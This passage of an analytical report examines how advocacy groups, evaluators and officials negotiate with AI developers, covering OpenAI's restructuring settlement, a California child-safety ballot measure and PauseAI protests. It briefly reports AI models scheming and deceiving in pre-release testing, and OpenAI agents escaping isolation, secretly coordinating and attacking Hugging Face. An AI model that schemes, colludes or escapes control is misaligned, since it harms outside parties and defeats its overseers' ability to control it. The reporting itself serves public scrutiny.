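Another commenter pointed out that radicals can speak freely about AI companies, while moderates have a relationship to protect. Shlegeris agreed, but said he does make harsh criticisms in private, sometimes to fairly large groups, so the constraint harms his own thinking less than the group's. It therefore mainly hurts people who aren't in those conversations, including the campaigners and legislators who could use what he knows.

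To show what he has gained in return, Shlegeris pointed to developers, including Google DeepMind, that now research AI control and plan to adopt some of it. A sceptic replied that the idea was obvious and the companies would probably have pursued it anyway. Shlegeris thinks working out the details and pressing for them made a big difference. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, which is a common difficulty with private influence.

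### The Sierra Club and Clorox

In January 2008 the Sierra Club, one of America's largest environmental groups, let the bleach maker Clorox put the club's name and logo on a new line of plant-based cleaning products called Green Works. The club was better known for suing companies than for working with them. The club received a share of the sales, which Resources puts at 5% of revenue.

Carl Pope, the Sierra Club's executive director, told Reuters Events that shoppers needed a name they could trust to sort out companies' environmental claims, and that the club had examined the products and the company very thoroughly. A letter to activists claimed that the club's Toxics committee had vetted the cleaners. But *Sierra Club expels Florida chapter amid 'sell-out'* reports that the committee's chair said it had not approved them.

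In March 2008 the club's national board removed the leaders of its 35,000-member Florida chapter, who had been highly critical of the deal, and suspended the chapter for four years. Harper's reported in *Before You Write That Next Check to the Sierra Club* (2008) that the club had never done this to a state chapter in its 116 years. The club said the removal had nothing to do with Clorox, and the timing doesn't prove otherwise. In May all six officers of a local group in northern Michigan resigned over the deal. The Associated Press article *Sierra Club, Clorox Deal Sparks Feud* also lists objections from chapters in five states, including Florida.

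The club refused to say how much it would earn. Two years later, Clorox's *Green Works® Natural Cleaners and Sierra Club® Celebrate Two-Year Anniversary* (2010) put the club's earnings at $645,000 for 2009 and just over $1.1 million in total. Pope later told the Los Angeles Times that the four-year contract had brought in $1.3 million (*Sierra Club leader departs amid discontent over group's direction*). The last two years therefore brought in only about $200,000. Over the four years, the payments averaged about a third of one per cent of the club's annual budget, which was nearly $100 million by the end.

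The payments were so small that it is hard to argue the club depended on them. It still defended Clorox on its website, although the deal covered only Green Works. It said that Clorox compared well with similar companies and that sodium hypochlorite, the disinfectant in Clorox's bleach, was relatively safe. Those statements may have been correct, but the club had staked its reputation on Clorox, which gave it a reason to defend the company regardless of the payments.

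Pope said of his fundraising in general that "some loss of flexibility for some increase in clout" was a risk worth taking. The Clorox contract lapsed by mutual consent under his successor as executive director, Michael Brune, who had worked for the Rainforest Action Network and Greenpeace. The Environmental Defense Fund, by contrast, accepts no donations from its corporate partners, and its 1990 alliance with McDonald's led the company to give up styrofoam packaging.

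### What a partnership does to other critics

A partnership with one group can also protect a company from others. Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024), in *Ripple effects*, studied protests, boycotts, lawsuits and collaborations between 136 environmental groups and 600 American companies. Companies faced fewer attacks from the rest of the movement, and less criticism from others such as the media, when they collaborated with a group known for fighting companies. The same was true when the partner had many connections with other groups and a reason to speak well of the company.

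Companies that face less conflict might find partners more easily. The researchers tried to rule this out by using differences in willingness to collaborate that were unrelated to conflict. If they succeeded, a negotiator with no authority over the attackers can still reduce the risk of attack after a settlement, because other groups hear good things about the company or trust the partner's judgement.

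That makes the negotiator more valuable to a company. The study measured how often critics attacked, and attacks can fall because the company has improved or because its partner has vouched for it. A company that wants less criticism benefits most from a partner with a reputation for toughness, but such a partner can also do the most harm to the rest of the movement if it is wrong about the company. An earlier version of the study appeared as "Co-opting Contention" in Odziemkowska's dissertation, *The Allies Of Others* (2019).

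*Frenemies* (Odziemkowska, 2022) used 25 years of data on environmental groups and Fortune 500 companies. It found that collaborations tended not to form when a group's supporters or fellow groups defined themselves by their opposition to companies. This was less of an obstacle for groups that cooperated with these hostile allies and didn't compete with them. Companies made collaboration harder by looking for partners after an attack, when a partnership was most likely to look like a betrayal.

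This may help explain why AI safety has no close equivalent of Compassion in World Farming. A group that advised OpenAI on its products and praised it in public would have to explain itself to donors and colleagues who think the company is endangering everyone. A partnership also isn't always the best way to change a company. Odziemkowska and Zhu argue in *Friend or Foe* that attacks lead companies to innovate more than collaboration does, because the threat of damage makes managers more willing to take risks.

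### Evaluators and the developers they test

Evaluators have closer access to AI developers than most advocates do, and they depend on it more, because without access to a model before its release they can't warn anyone about it in time. They can depend on developers even without being paid by them. METR, a non-profit, says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but developers have given it free access to models and computing credits.

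For its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR could read the model's reasoning and received answers to questions about how OpenAI had trained it. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR disclosed this condition in the report and said that it applied to none of the other reports on its website. Readers could therefore discount the report, but they couldn't know what METR might have written without the condition.

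Apollo Research, which started with philanthropic grants, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version, even for use inside Anthropic. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model and said that it had since largely fixed the problem. This is good evidence that an evaluator can give a developer bad news and that the public can hear it, although in this case the public heard it through the developer's own report.

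The UK AI Security Institute has a more secure position because the government funds it, but it has relied on voluntary agreements with developers for early access to their models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. A finding about the whole industry is easier to publish than one that singles out a company whose cooperation the institute will need again.

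METR published a much more specific finding in August 2026, in its investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the company's systems during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

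The report embarrassed OpenAI, and METR could hardly have written it without the company's records. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, so OpenAI could no longer keep it secret. The case shows that a developer may open its records to an outsider after a failure becomes public. It is less clear whether a developer would do so for a failure known only to its own staff.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, as part of Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could notice problems that tests of a finished model would miss, but they would also work every day alongside the staff they were judging. Shlegeris, who is relaxed about working with AI companies from outside, thinks working inside one carries substantial risks to a person's judgement.

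Both commitments are voluntary, so each company can withdraw its own. An embedded evaluator that needs the developer's consent to publish is closer to a consultant. It would be much more useful to outsiders if someone other than the developer appointed and paid it, and if it could publish a serious warning without permission.

### Money and friendship around Anthropic

AI safety groups had ties to Anthropic's founders before the company existed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the grant announcement that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky, who married Daniela, joined the company in 2025.

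Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in it. Paul Christiano founded the research centre that METR grew out of, and was later one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board.

Those involved have answers to the suspicion of favouritism. Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties at the time. Moskovitz has since moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle, so he no longer profits personally, although the amount of charitable money still depends on the company's value. METR has a rule against payment. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic only a C+ in its 2025 safety ratings, though this was the best grade of any developer.

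These answers address deliberate favours better than subtler influence. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay complained that Open Philanthropy often didn't explain its decisions, even to the groups it funded, so people had to guess what it would support. A funder doesn't need to punish anyone for criticising a developer if applicants already suspect that criticism will count against them. Other commenters thought the commenter exaggerated the funder's control over opinion.

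Formal power over a developer also has limits. OpenAI's board, which included people close to the safety movement, dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs, which left the board with little practical power to enforce its decision. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

### Telling access from capture

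Outsiders can't read the private memos, but they can check other things, most informatively whether the negotiator has published something that hurts its partner and that the partner could have kept secret. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 comes closer to this than METR's report on Hugging Face, because nobody outside would have known about the early version. One example isn't enough, however, since a developer may tolerate some criticism to make the evaluator look independent.

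It is a good sign when a negotiator discloses its terms, even if the terms are bad. METR told readers who had approved its GPT-5 report. The Sierra Club's members could see its logo on the bottle, but the club hid the payments it received from them. A negotiator may have to keep a company's technical secrets, but it seldom has a good reason to conceal who pays it or who can veto its reports.

How a group treats its own experts and critics also matters. The Sierra Club's leaders claimed the support of a committee that had not given it. That is a stronger warning sign than members' anger about the deal, because a sensible compromise can also anger members. It is also a warning sign when a group defends its partner on matters outside the agreement, as the club did with bleach.

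A group's influence over a text is easier to judge if somebody keeps the earlier drafts. Comparing them with the final version would show whether the group added something new, as CeSIA says it did at UNESCO, or endorsed what officials already intended. A similar record for developers would show what an evaluator recommended before a release and what the company did in response.

A quiet tone is a poor guide to a negotiator's independence. Many useful negotiators are polite, and Shlegeris's sharpest criticisms may be ones the public never hears. A fall in protests is also ambiguous, since a partner's reputation can cause it. A better test is what would make the negotiator walk away and whether it realistically could. The Sierra Club could easily afford to lose Clorox's money. An evaluator whose work depends on seeing unreleased models would find it much harder to leave, so it needs to state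 in advance what would make it leave.

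## Two negotiations with OpenAI: its restructuring and the California child-safety measure

An evaluator needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had much more leverage over OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, because the company could hardly restructure over their objections. A few months after settling with them, OpenAI made a deal with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group with no official power.

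### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money, and capped investors' profits. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, investors put in another $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional business.

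That December OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a public purpose against the interests of shareholders. The corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science, but would no longer control the company.

Several campaigns attacked the plan. Former OpenAI employees, lawyers and advocates formed Not For Private Gain, which sent open letters to the two attorneys general in April and May 2025. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit groups, wanted the value OpenAI had built up as a charity to stay with the public. The OpenAI Files, a website, gathered evidence of conflicts of interest on OpenAI's board.

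The attorneys general had legal authority over the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, in this case "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review on 9 October 2024, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta of California. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control and proposed a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would still oversee.

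The two officials spent the next five months negotiating over the new plan while also criticising OpenAI in public. In September they met its lawyers in Delaware. Later that week they sent the company a letter about a Californian teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and about a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They wrote that OpenAI's safeguards "did not work", according to WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025).

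Bonta's office and OpenAI signed an agreement dated 27 October 2025 (California Department of Justice, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025). The next day, Jennings announced that she would not object either, on very similar terms.

### What the campaigners won and lost

The table compares the signed memorandum with what campaigners wanted, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The group set out some of these wishes, such as staff for the safety committee, only after the deal. The last column draws mainly on a September progress report by Not For Private Gain (2026) and on the *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published that October.

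| Subject | What campaigners wanted | What the memorandum requires | About a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission and profit | The mission comes first in every decision | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | The rule is in the company's charter, but campaigners doubt that OpenAI follows it |
| Control | The nonprofit manages the business, as before | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | The nonprofit still has these powers |
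| Unsafe models | The nonprofit can stop a release | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The committee's chair has testified to two formal requests for delay |
| Separate boards | Directors with no duty to the company's shareholders | Within a year, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 |
| Staff for oversight | Full-time staff and experts for the safety committee | The company supplies the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs | No sign of dedicated oversight staff by September 2026 |
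| AGI | The nonprofit decides what happens to it | Nothing specific | Lost |
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and to help it | The company publishes the Charter as its principles | The Charter is still online, but OpenAI hasn't explained how it would keep the promise |
| Money | The nonprofit receives all profits above the investors' cap | No cap, but the terms must be financially fair to the nonprofit | The nonprofit's shares are worth nearly $200 billion |
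| Public reporting | Regular disclosure | A public report at least once a year | None by September 2026 |

Not For Private Gain calls the first of these terms the most important. It bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security, and OpenAI's original proposal had no such rule. But the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions, such as which laws the company lobbies against. The memorandum also leaves "safety and security" largely undefined, and a September 2024 document setting out the committee's powers is not public.

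The campaigners' worst losses were over AGI and the profit cap. OpenAI had once said that the nonprofit would govern AGI, and had presented the cap as a way to share any enormous profits with humanity. In place of the cap, the nonprofit received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. In January 2025 the press had reported a stake of about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19%. The nonprofit will get more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

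Campaigners disagreed about the result. Not For Private Gain called it "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. The consumer group Public Citizen called it impermissible. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that advocates and outside experts saw weaknesses in it.

### Checking the promises

The report card describes Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum, made at the last minute for publicity. OpenAI did have bad publicity to counter, having admitted less than two months earlier that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But it made the appointment about seven weeks before the deadline. The memorandum would also have let OpenAI meet the requirement by taking an existing director off the company's board. OpenAI instead brought in a new director who had worked on AI safety for years. Not For Private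 Gain had asked for somebody new with relevant expertise, so on this point the campaigners got slightly more than the officials had required.

The report card's criticism of the board as a whole is better supported. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. They have to consider investors as company directors while owing a duty to humanity as nonprofit directors. The memorandum provides for annual training on keeping the two roles separate, given by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

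Two of the report card's other charges need qualifying. It says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. The Conversation's article does report that the word "safely" was missing from the mission statement in a tax form released in November 2025, but the memorandum ties the mission to OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, not to its tax forms. The report card also says that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly, but the memorandum promises only what the nonprofit "reasonably requires" and doesn't mention staff for the committee.

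Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 commitments and could confirm that OpenAI was keeping five. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, mostly because nothing suggested otherwise. For the remaining seven, it had doubts, lacked information or was still waiting for a deadline. Christiano's appointment, which came after the group wrote its report, settles one of those seven. The number of confirmed commitments is low for an agreement that several skilled lawyers were watching closely, and secrecy explains this more than proven breaches do.

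The best evidence that the committee has any effect is its chair's testimony in a lawsuit. In May 2026, Zico Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. But the dates of those delays aren't known, and the committee had the same authority before the restructuring, so the memorandum may have protected an existing check without strengthening it.

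Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee did before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. If anyone told the directors and the committee about the problem, these look like decisions in which they should consider only the mission.

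### Why OpenAI gave way

The officials' legal power probably mattered most. OpenAI needed a new structure to satisfy its investors, and two months after the settlement the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. Bonta and Jennings could wait, but each month of delay was expensive for OpenAI, and no campaign group could have imposed a comparable cost.

Jennings opened her review about six months before Not For Private Gain's first letter, so the group did not start the process. But OpenAI dropped its first plan within weeks of that letter. An Associated Press report on WTOP's site says the change followed discussions with nonprofit groups and with Jennings and Bonta. Jennings's office credits only prompting by the two officials.

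Campaigners may have had more influence over the details. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, it didn't say what control would mean. Not For Private Gain sent its second letter a week later, and the October terms answered many of the concerns in it. One was the Charter, which a lawyer in Jennings's office later described as one of the key concessions. The officials could have thought of it themselves, as the Charter is a public document, and without their drafts nobody can trace a clause to a campaigner's letter. Still, detailed legal arguments from people who had worked at OpenAI must have been useful to two offices negotiating with one of the world's richest start-ups.

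Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, was meanwhile suing the company over its move away from its charitable purpose. The lawsuit was a serious threat because a court could have undone the restructuring, but it also gave OpenAI a way to answer its other critics. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) dismissed a petition against its plans and noted that Musk was already making some of the same arguments in court.

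The settlement did not end Musk's attack. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The case went to trial in 2026 and produced Kolter's testimony and much of the report card's material on the business interests of OpenAI's directors. OpenAI had settled with the attorneys general because they offered permission to restructure, which was valuable even if every critic carried on.

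Bonta also had aims of his own. The first commitment in the memorandum keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and the preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. Asianet Newsable, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Sam Altman had personally assured Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would stay and grow in the state. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this promise alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. A state official can properly want jobs for his state, but a company can sometimes satisfy him with concessions that do nothing for safety, and campaigners have no say in how he weighs jobs against safety.

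### Bonta goes to court

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. These are one side's claims at the start of a case. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face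 hack*) that it had been transparent and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had found.

In the memorandum, OpenAI had agreed that its senior staff would meet with Bonta's office at least every quarter and that it would give the office timely information about its operations. If the complaint is accurate, Bonta did not learn what he needed to know about escaped agents from those meetings and had to use subpoenas. He also sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could have used even if he had never signed an agreement.

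The memorandum left him free to sue. Under its terms, it has no effect on other litigation and he waives none of his rights. OpenAI got none of the protection from future lawsuits that the tobacco companies had sought in 1997, so he could attack it again a year after settling.

### Rival ballot measures on chatbots and children

In 2025 Common Sense Media co-sponsored a California bill to restrict children's use of AI chatbots. OpenAI and other technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. Common Sense then pursued a ballot measure, which lets Californians pass a law themselves by vote if enough of them first sign a petition for it.

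OpenAI responded in December with its own ballot measure. The measure copied a law Newsom had already signed, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Under both proposals, whichever got more "yes" votes would prevail. Common Sense therefore risked running a costly campaign after which voters might still choose a measure that changed almost nothing. Critics called OpenAI's move manipulative, according to CalMatters.

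On 9 January 2026 the two sides announced that they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) stressed that it had written the combined measure itself. Among other things, the measure would:

- make companies estimate users' ages and apply protective settings for those under 18
- ban advertising aimed at children, and the sale of their data without a parent's consent
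- stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependence or simulating romance with children
- give parents controls, and alerts if a child shows signs of self-harm
- require yearly risk assessments, and independent audits that go to the state's attorney general.

Common Sense gave up three parts of its original proposal: a ban on smartphones in schools, which had little to do with OpenAI; a rule keeping minors off any chatbot capable of sexually explicit conversation; and a right for people to sue companies themselves. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reports that the merged version relied on the attorney general and financial penalties instead of private lawsuits. That change was probably valuable to OpenAI, which was already facing several lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for delusions and suicides, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California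 teenager.

OpenAI also pledged at least $10 million to the campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*. That is a small sum in California politics, where Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million in 2020 on a single measure to exempt themselves from an employment law.

OpenAI gained more than money. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told KQED that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was essential to the company's "societal license" to operate (*OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*). The two organisations had produced educational material on AI together the year before. Jim Steyer, who founded Common Sense, said he would use whatever strategy got protections into law.

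The merged measure needed 874,641 signatures to reach the November ballot. It would have amended the state constitution, which requires signatures equal to 8% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. An early version of CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) gave the figure as 546,651, which is the 5% threshold for an ordinary law. Other outlets repeated that number, and CalMatters later corrected it.

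### The objections of other advocates

Two groups that had sponsored AI laws in California, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, sent lawmakers a letter opposing the merged measure. They argued that it would exempt AI companies from stronger laws already in force. They also objected that it defined "severe harms" too narrowly, leaving out the mental and emotional distress a chatbot can cause. CITED's John Bennett told reporters he was first alarmed that Steyer had negotiated alone. Common Sense had been lobbying with a wider group of child and consumer advocates but left them out of the talks.

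LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports Bennett's other main objection, that any change after the measure passed would need two-thirds of the legislature, which would make it hard to respond when chatbots created new dangers. He suspected that this was why OpenAI had wanted the deal. Steve Padilla, the state senator behind the law that OpenAI had copied, welcomed the merger but thought the constitution was the wrong place for such rules.

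Making a law hard to amend also protects it from being weakened, and AI safety advocates have seen a new president cancel an executive order on AI almost at once. If the measure had been as strong as Common Sense's first draft, this protection might have been a reason to support it. The difficulty of amending it is a stronger objection to a compromise, because a company that expects tougher rules later has good reason to accept moderate ones now if they will be hard to change.

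Steyer's tactics also puzzled Bennett. Advocates usually propose a very strong ballot measure, he said, and then use it to bargain with the legislature. Steyer had made his concessions to OpenAI before that bargaining started. But Steyer had already tried the legislature once, and the governor had vetoed the resulting bill.

### The coalition OpenAI funded

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then began asking child-safety groups to endorse a set of policy proposals. Its requests did not mention that OpenAI's lawyers had founded the coalition or that OpenAI funded it. The San Francisco Standard broke the story, and Futurism relays its findings. At least two organisations withdrew their support when they learned of OpenAI's role. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, declined to join and said he didn't want OpenAI to write its own rules for how it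 deals with children.

Common Sense's name was publicly attached to the measure, though this account contains no evidence that it knew how the coalition was recruiting. Even so, the episode hurt any negotiator in its position. Advocates who suspected OpenAI of using Common Sense for its credibility now had an example of the company using other groups' names without telling them whom they were helping.

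OpenAI had itself complained about hidden backers. Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, filed two ballot proposals to create state bodies that would hold AI companies to their commitments. OpenAI found that his stepsister worked for Anthropic and that his mother was a friend of an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case to OpenAI, and it asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate. Oldham said he had written the proposals alone, with help from chatbots. Anthropic denied any involvement and opposed the proposals. Oldham withdrew both in February 2026, blaming "threats and intimidation", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026).

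OpenAI's suspicion had some basis, since competitors do fund campaigns against each other. But Oldham had no money or organisation and gave up, while Common Sense had both and got a deal.

### Adam's Law

The effort to regulate children's chatbots seems to have moved from the ballot to the legislature. Steyer said in January that he would prefer this because it would save the cost of a campaign. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reported in September that OpenAI had taken part in negotiations over the new law, evidently named after Adam Raine. She described this as a change in the company's approach to state regulation and thought the law could become a national standard.

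It is uncertain how the ballot campaign ended, or how much it contributed to Adam's Law. The threat of a popular vote, the lawsuits, the attorneys general and the fear of harsher rules, such as Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, may all have helped persuade OpenAI to negotiate. A law made by the legislature avoids Padilla's objection, because legislators can amend it as chatbots change. It also lets other advocates argue over the text in public hearings, which they could not do when Steyer negotiated with OpenAI.

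### How the two negotiators compared

Bonta and Jennings had little to lose by refusing a bad offer. If they had objected, OpenAI would have had to fight them in court while its investors waited. Common Sense could also refuse, but it would then have had to collect hundreds of thousands of signatures and beat a far better-funded rival measure. OpenAI had made refusal harder for Common Sense by filing that rival measure before the two sides agreed on anything, but it had no similar way to weaken the attorneys general.

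Common Sense still had leverage. Its polls showed overwhelming support for protecting children from AI, and OpenAI would have had to oppose a popular cause while grieving parents were suing the company. The merged measure went well beyond the one OpenAI had filed in December but fell short of Common Sense's own. Whether the deal was a good one for Steyer depends on how likely he was to win without it, and no published evidence establishes that.

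The negotiators in the two cases also had different relationships with campaigners. In the restructuring, Not For Private Gain published its demands and the attorneys general bargained with OpenAI. Because these roles were separate from the start, each could disagree with the other without breaking faith. When the deal fell short, the group said so, thanked the officials and began checking OpenAI's compliance. On the child-safety measure, Common Sense had been one campaigner among several, and when it settled alone, its allies learned the terms at the same time as the public. As with Matthew Myers in the tobacco talks, the people left out became some of the deal's first opponents.

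Enforcement depended heavily on Bonta's office in both cases. Disputes under the memorandum go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. But only Bonta and OpenAI are parties to it, so campaigners who suspect a breach have to persuade him to act. His lawsuit shows he will take OpenAI to court, though a later attorney general might not. The merged ballot measure would have relied on the same office to investigate and penalise companies. Under Common Sense's original proposal, a family could have sued without waiting for the attorney general.

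## Protests at the developers' offices and the demand for a conditional pause

The attorneys general and Common Sense Media bargained with OpenAI over how it is governed and how children use its chatbot, but neither asked it to stop building more powerful models. Many of the people who have protested outside developers' offices since 2025 want developers to stop, though some of their demands are much smaller.

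### PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind

Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, promising to be open about how it tests its models and to disclose whether governments or other outsiders take part. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Journalists noticed the omission before any protester did, and by 9 April Fortune (2025) had reported critics' view that Google had broken its promise. About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page summary that one expert on AI governance called "meager".

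PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters on 30 June. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) lists three demands: that the company count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for the safety reports on all its future models, and, for each release, name the government agencies and independent groups that tested the model and give the dates of testing. PauseAI said openly that it ultimately wanted a moratorium on frontier development, but for now it asked only that Google keep promises it had already made.

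In August, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) put the same demands to the company's chief executive. After the group's volunteers emailed their representatives, 63 politicians from the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures signed the letter.

These demands take little effort to meet and are easy to check. Anyone can compare the date of a release with the date of its safety report and see whether the report names the testers. The quality of the tests is much harder to judge, but PauseAI wasn't asking for better tests.

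Google conceded nothing. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a spokesperson said that the company was already keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. Google had earlier refused to tell journalists whether the institute was involved, so the campaigners got part of an answer, though the spokesperson didn't say when the institute had done its tests. This is probably the clearest result that can be credited to any protest in this section. Google also published a longer report on the model in late June, but it had promised one in May, before the protest.

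Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was about as thin as Google DeepMind's, and OpenAI had declined to publish one for GPT-4.1. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the opinion of British politicians matters most, and it had a better reputation on safety to lose. The Rainforest Action Network targeted Ford rather than General Motors for similar reasons.

### A pause if everyone else pauses

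In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike outside developers' offices. One, the former AI safety researcher Michaël Trazzi, sat outside Google DeepMind and asked Hassabis to state publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major developers agreed to do the same. *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (The San Francisco Standard, 2025) reports that Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode. Denys Sheremet, who had begun the strike with him, continued. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the strikes drew press coverage but no response from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

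Trazzi later built Stop the AI Race around the same idea. Its only demand is that the chief executive of every major developer publicly promise to pause if all the others "credibly" do too (Financial Express, 2026).

This conditional pause would be an enormous change if it took effect, but promising it requires little of a developer at first. A chief executive could make the pledge in a sentence, and the company would carry on as before until all its rivals were ready to stop. The pledge itself would be easy to verify, but nobody could check in advance whether the company would honour it. Somebody would also have to decide when the rivals' promises had become credible. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he joined the July march because the movement had an actual objective that developers could conceivably meet.

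Hassabis has come closest to meeting the demand for a conditional pause. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), and he spoke of an old hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near. He was answering a hypothetical question and did not commit Google DeepMind to anything.

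Campaigners still made good use of the answer. When a demand is addressed to every developer at once, each can wait for the others, and no single company stands out for refusing. After Davos, campaigners could point to the executives who had not gone as far as Hassabis. In its press release for the London march of 28 February, PauseAI (2026) cited his support and called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to match it.

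| Date | Protest | Main demand | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Keep the Seoul promises | PauseAI's biggest up to then |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Immediate stop at Anthropic, conditional pause at Google DeepMind | Three strikers |
| 28 February 2026 | March from OpenAI to Google and Meta, London | Chief executives to back a pause | More than 300, by PauseAI's count |
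| March 2026 | March from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Conditional pause | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | March from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Conditional pause | About 400 |
| 17 September 2026 | March from OpenAI to Anthropic and City Hall, San Francisco | Pause, global treaty, local state of emergency | Dozens |
| 20 October 2026 | Walkout in 50 American cities and on college campuses | Freeze on development, and action by Congress | About two dozen at OpenAI |
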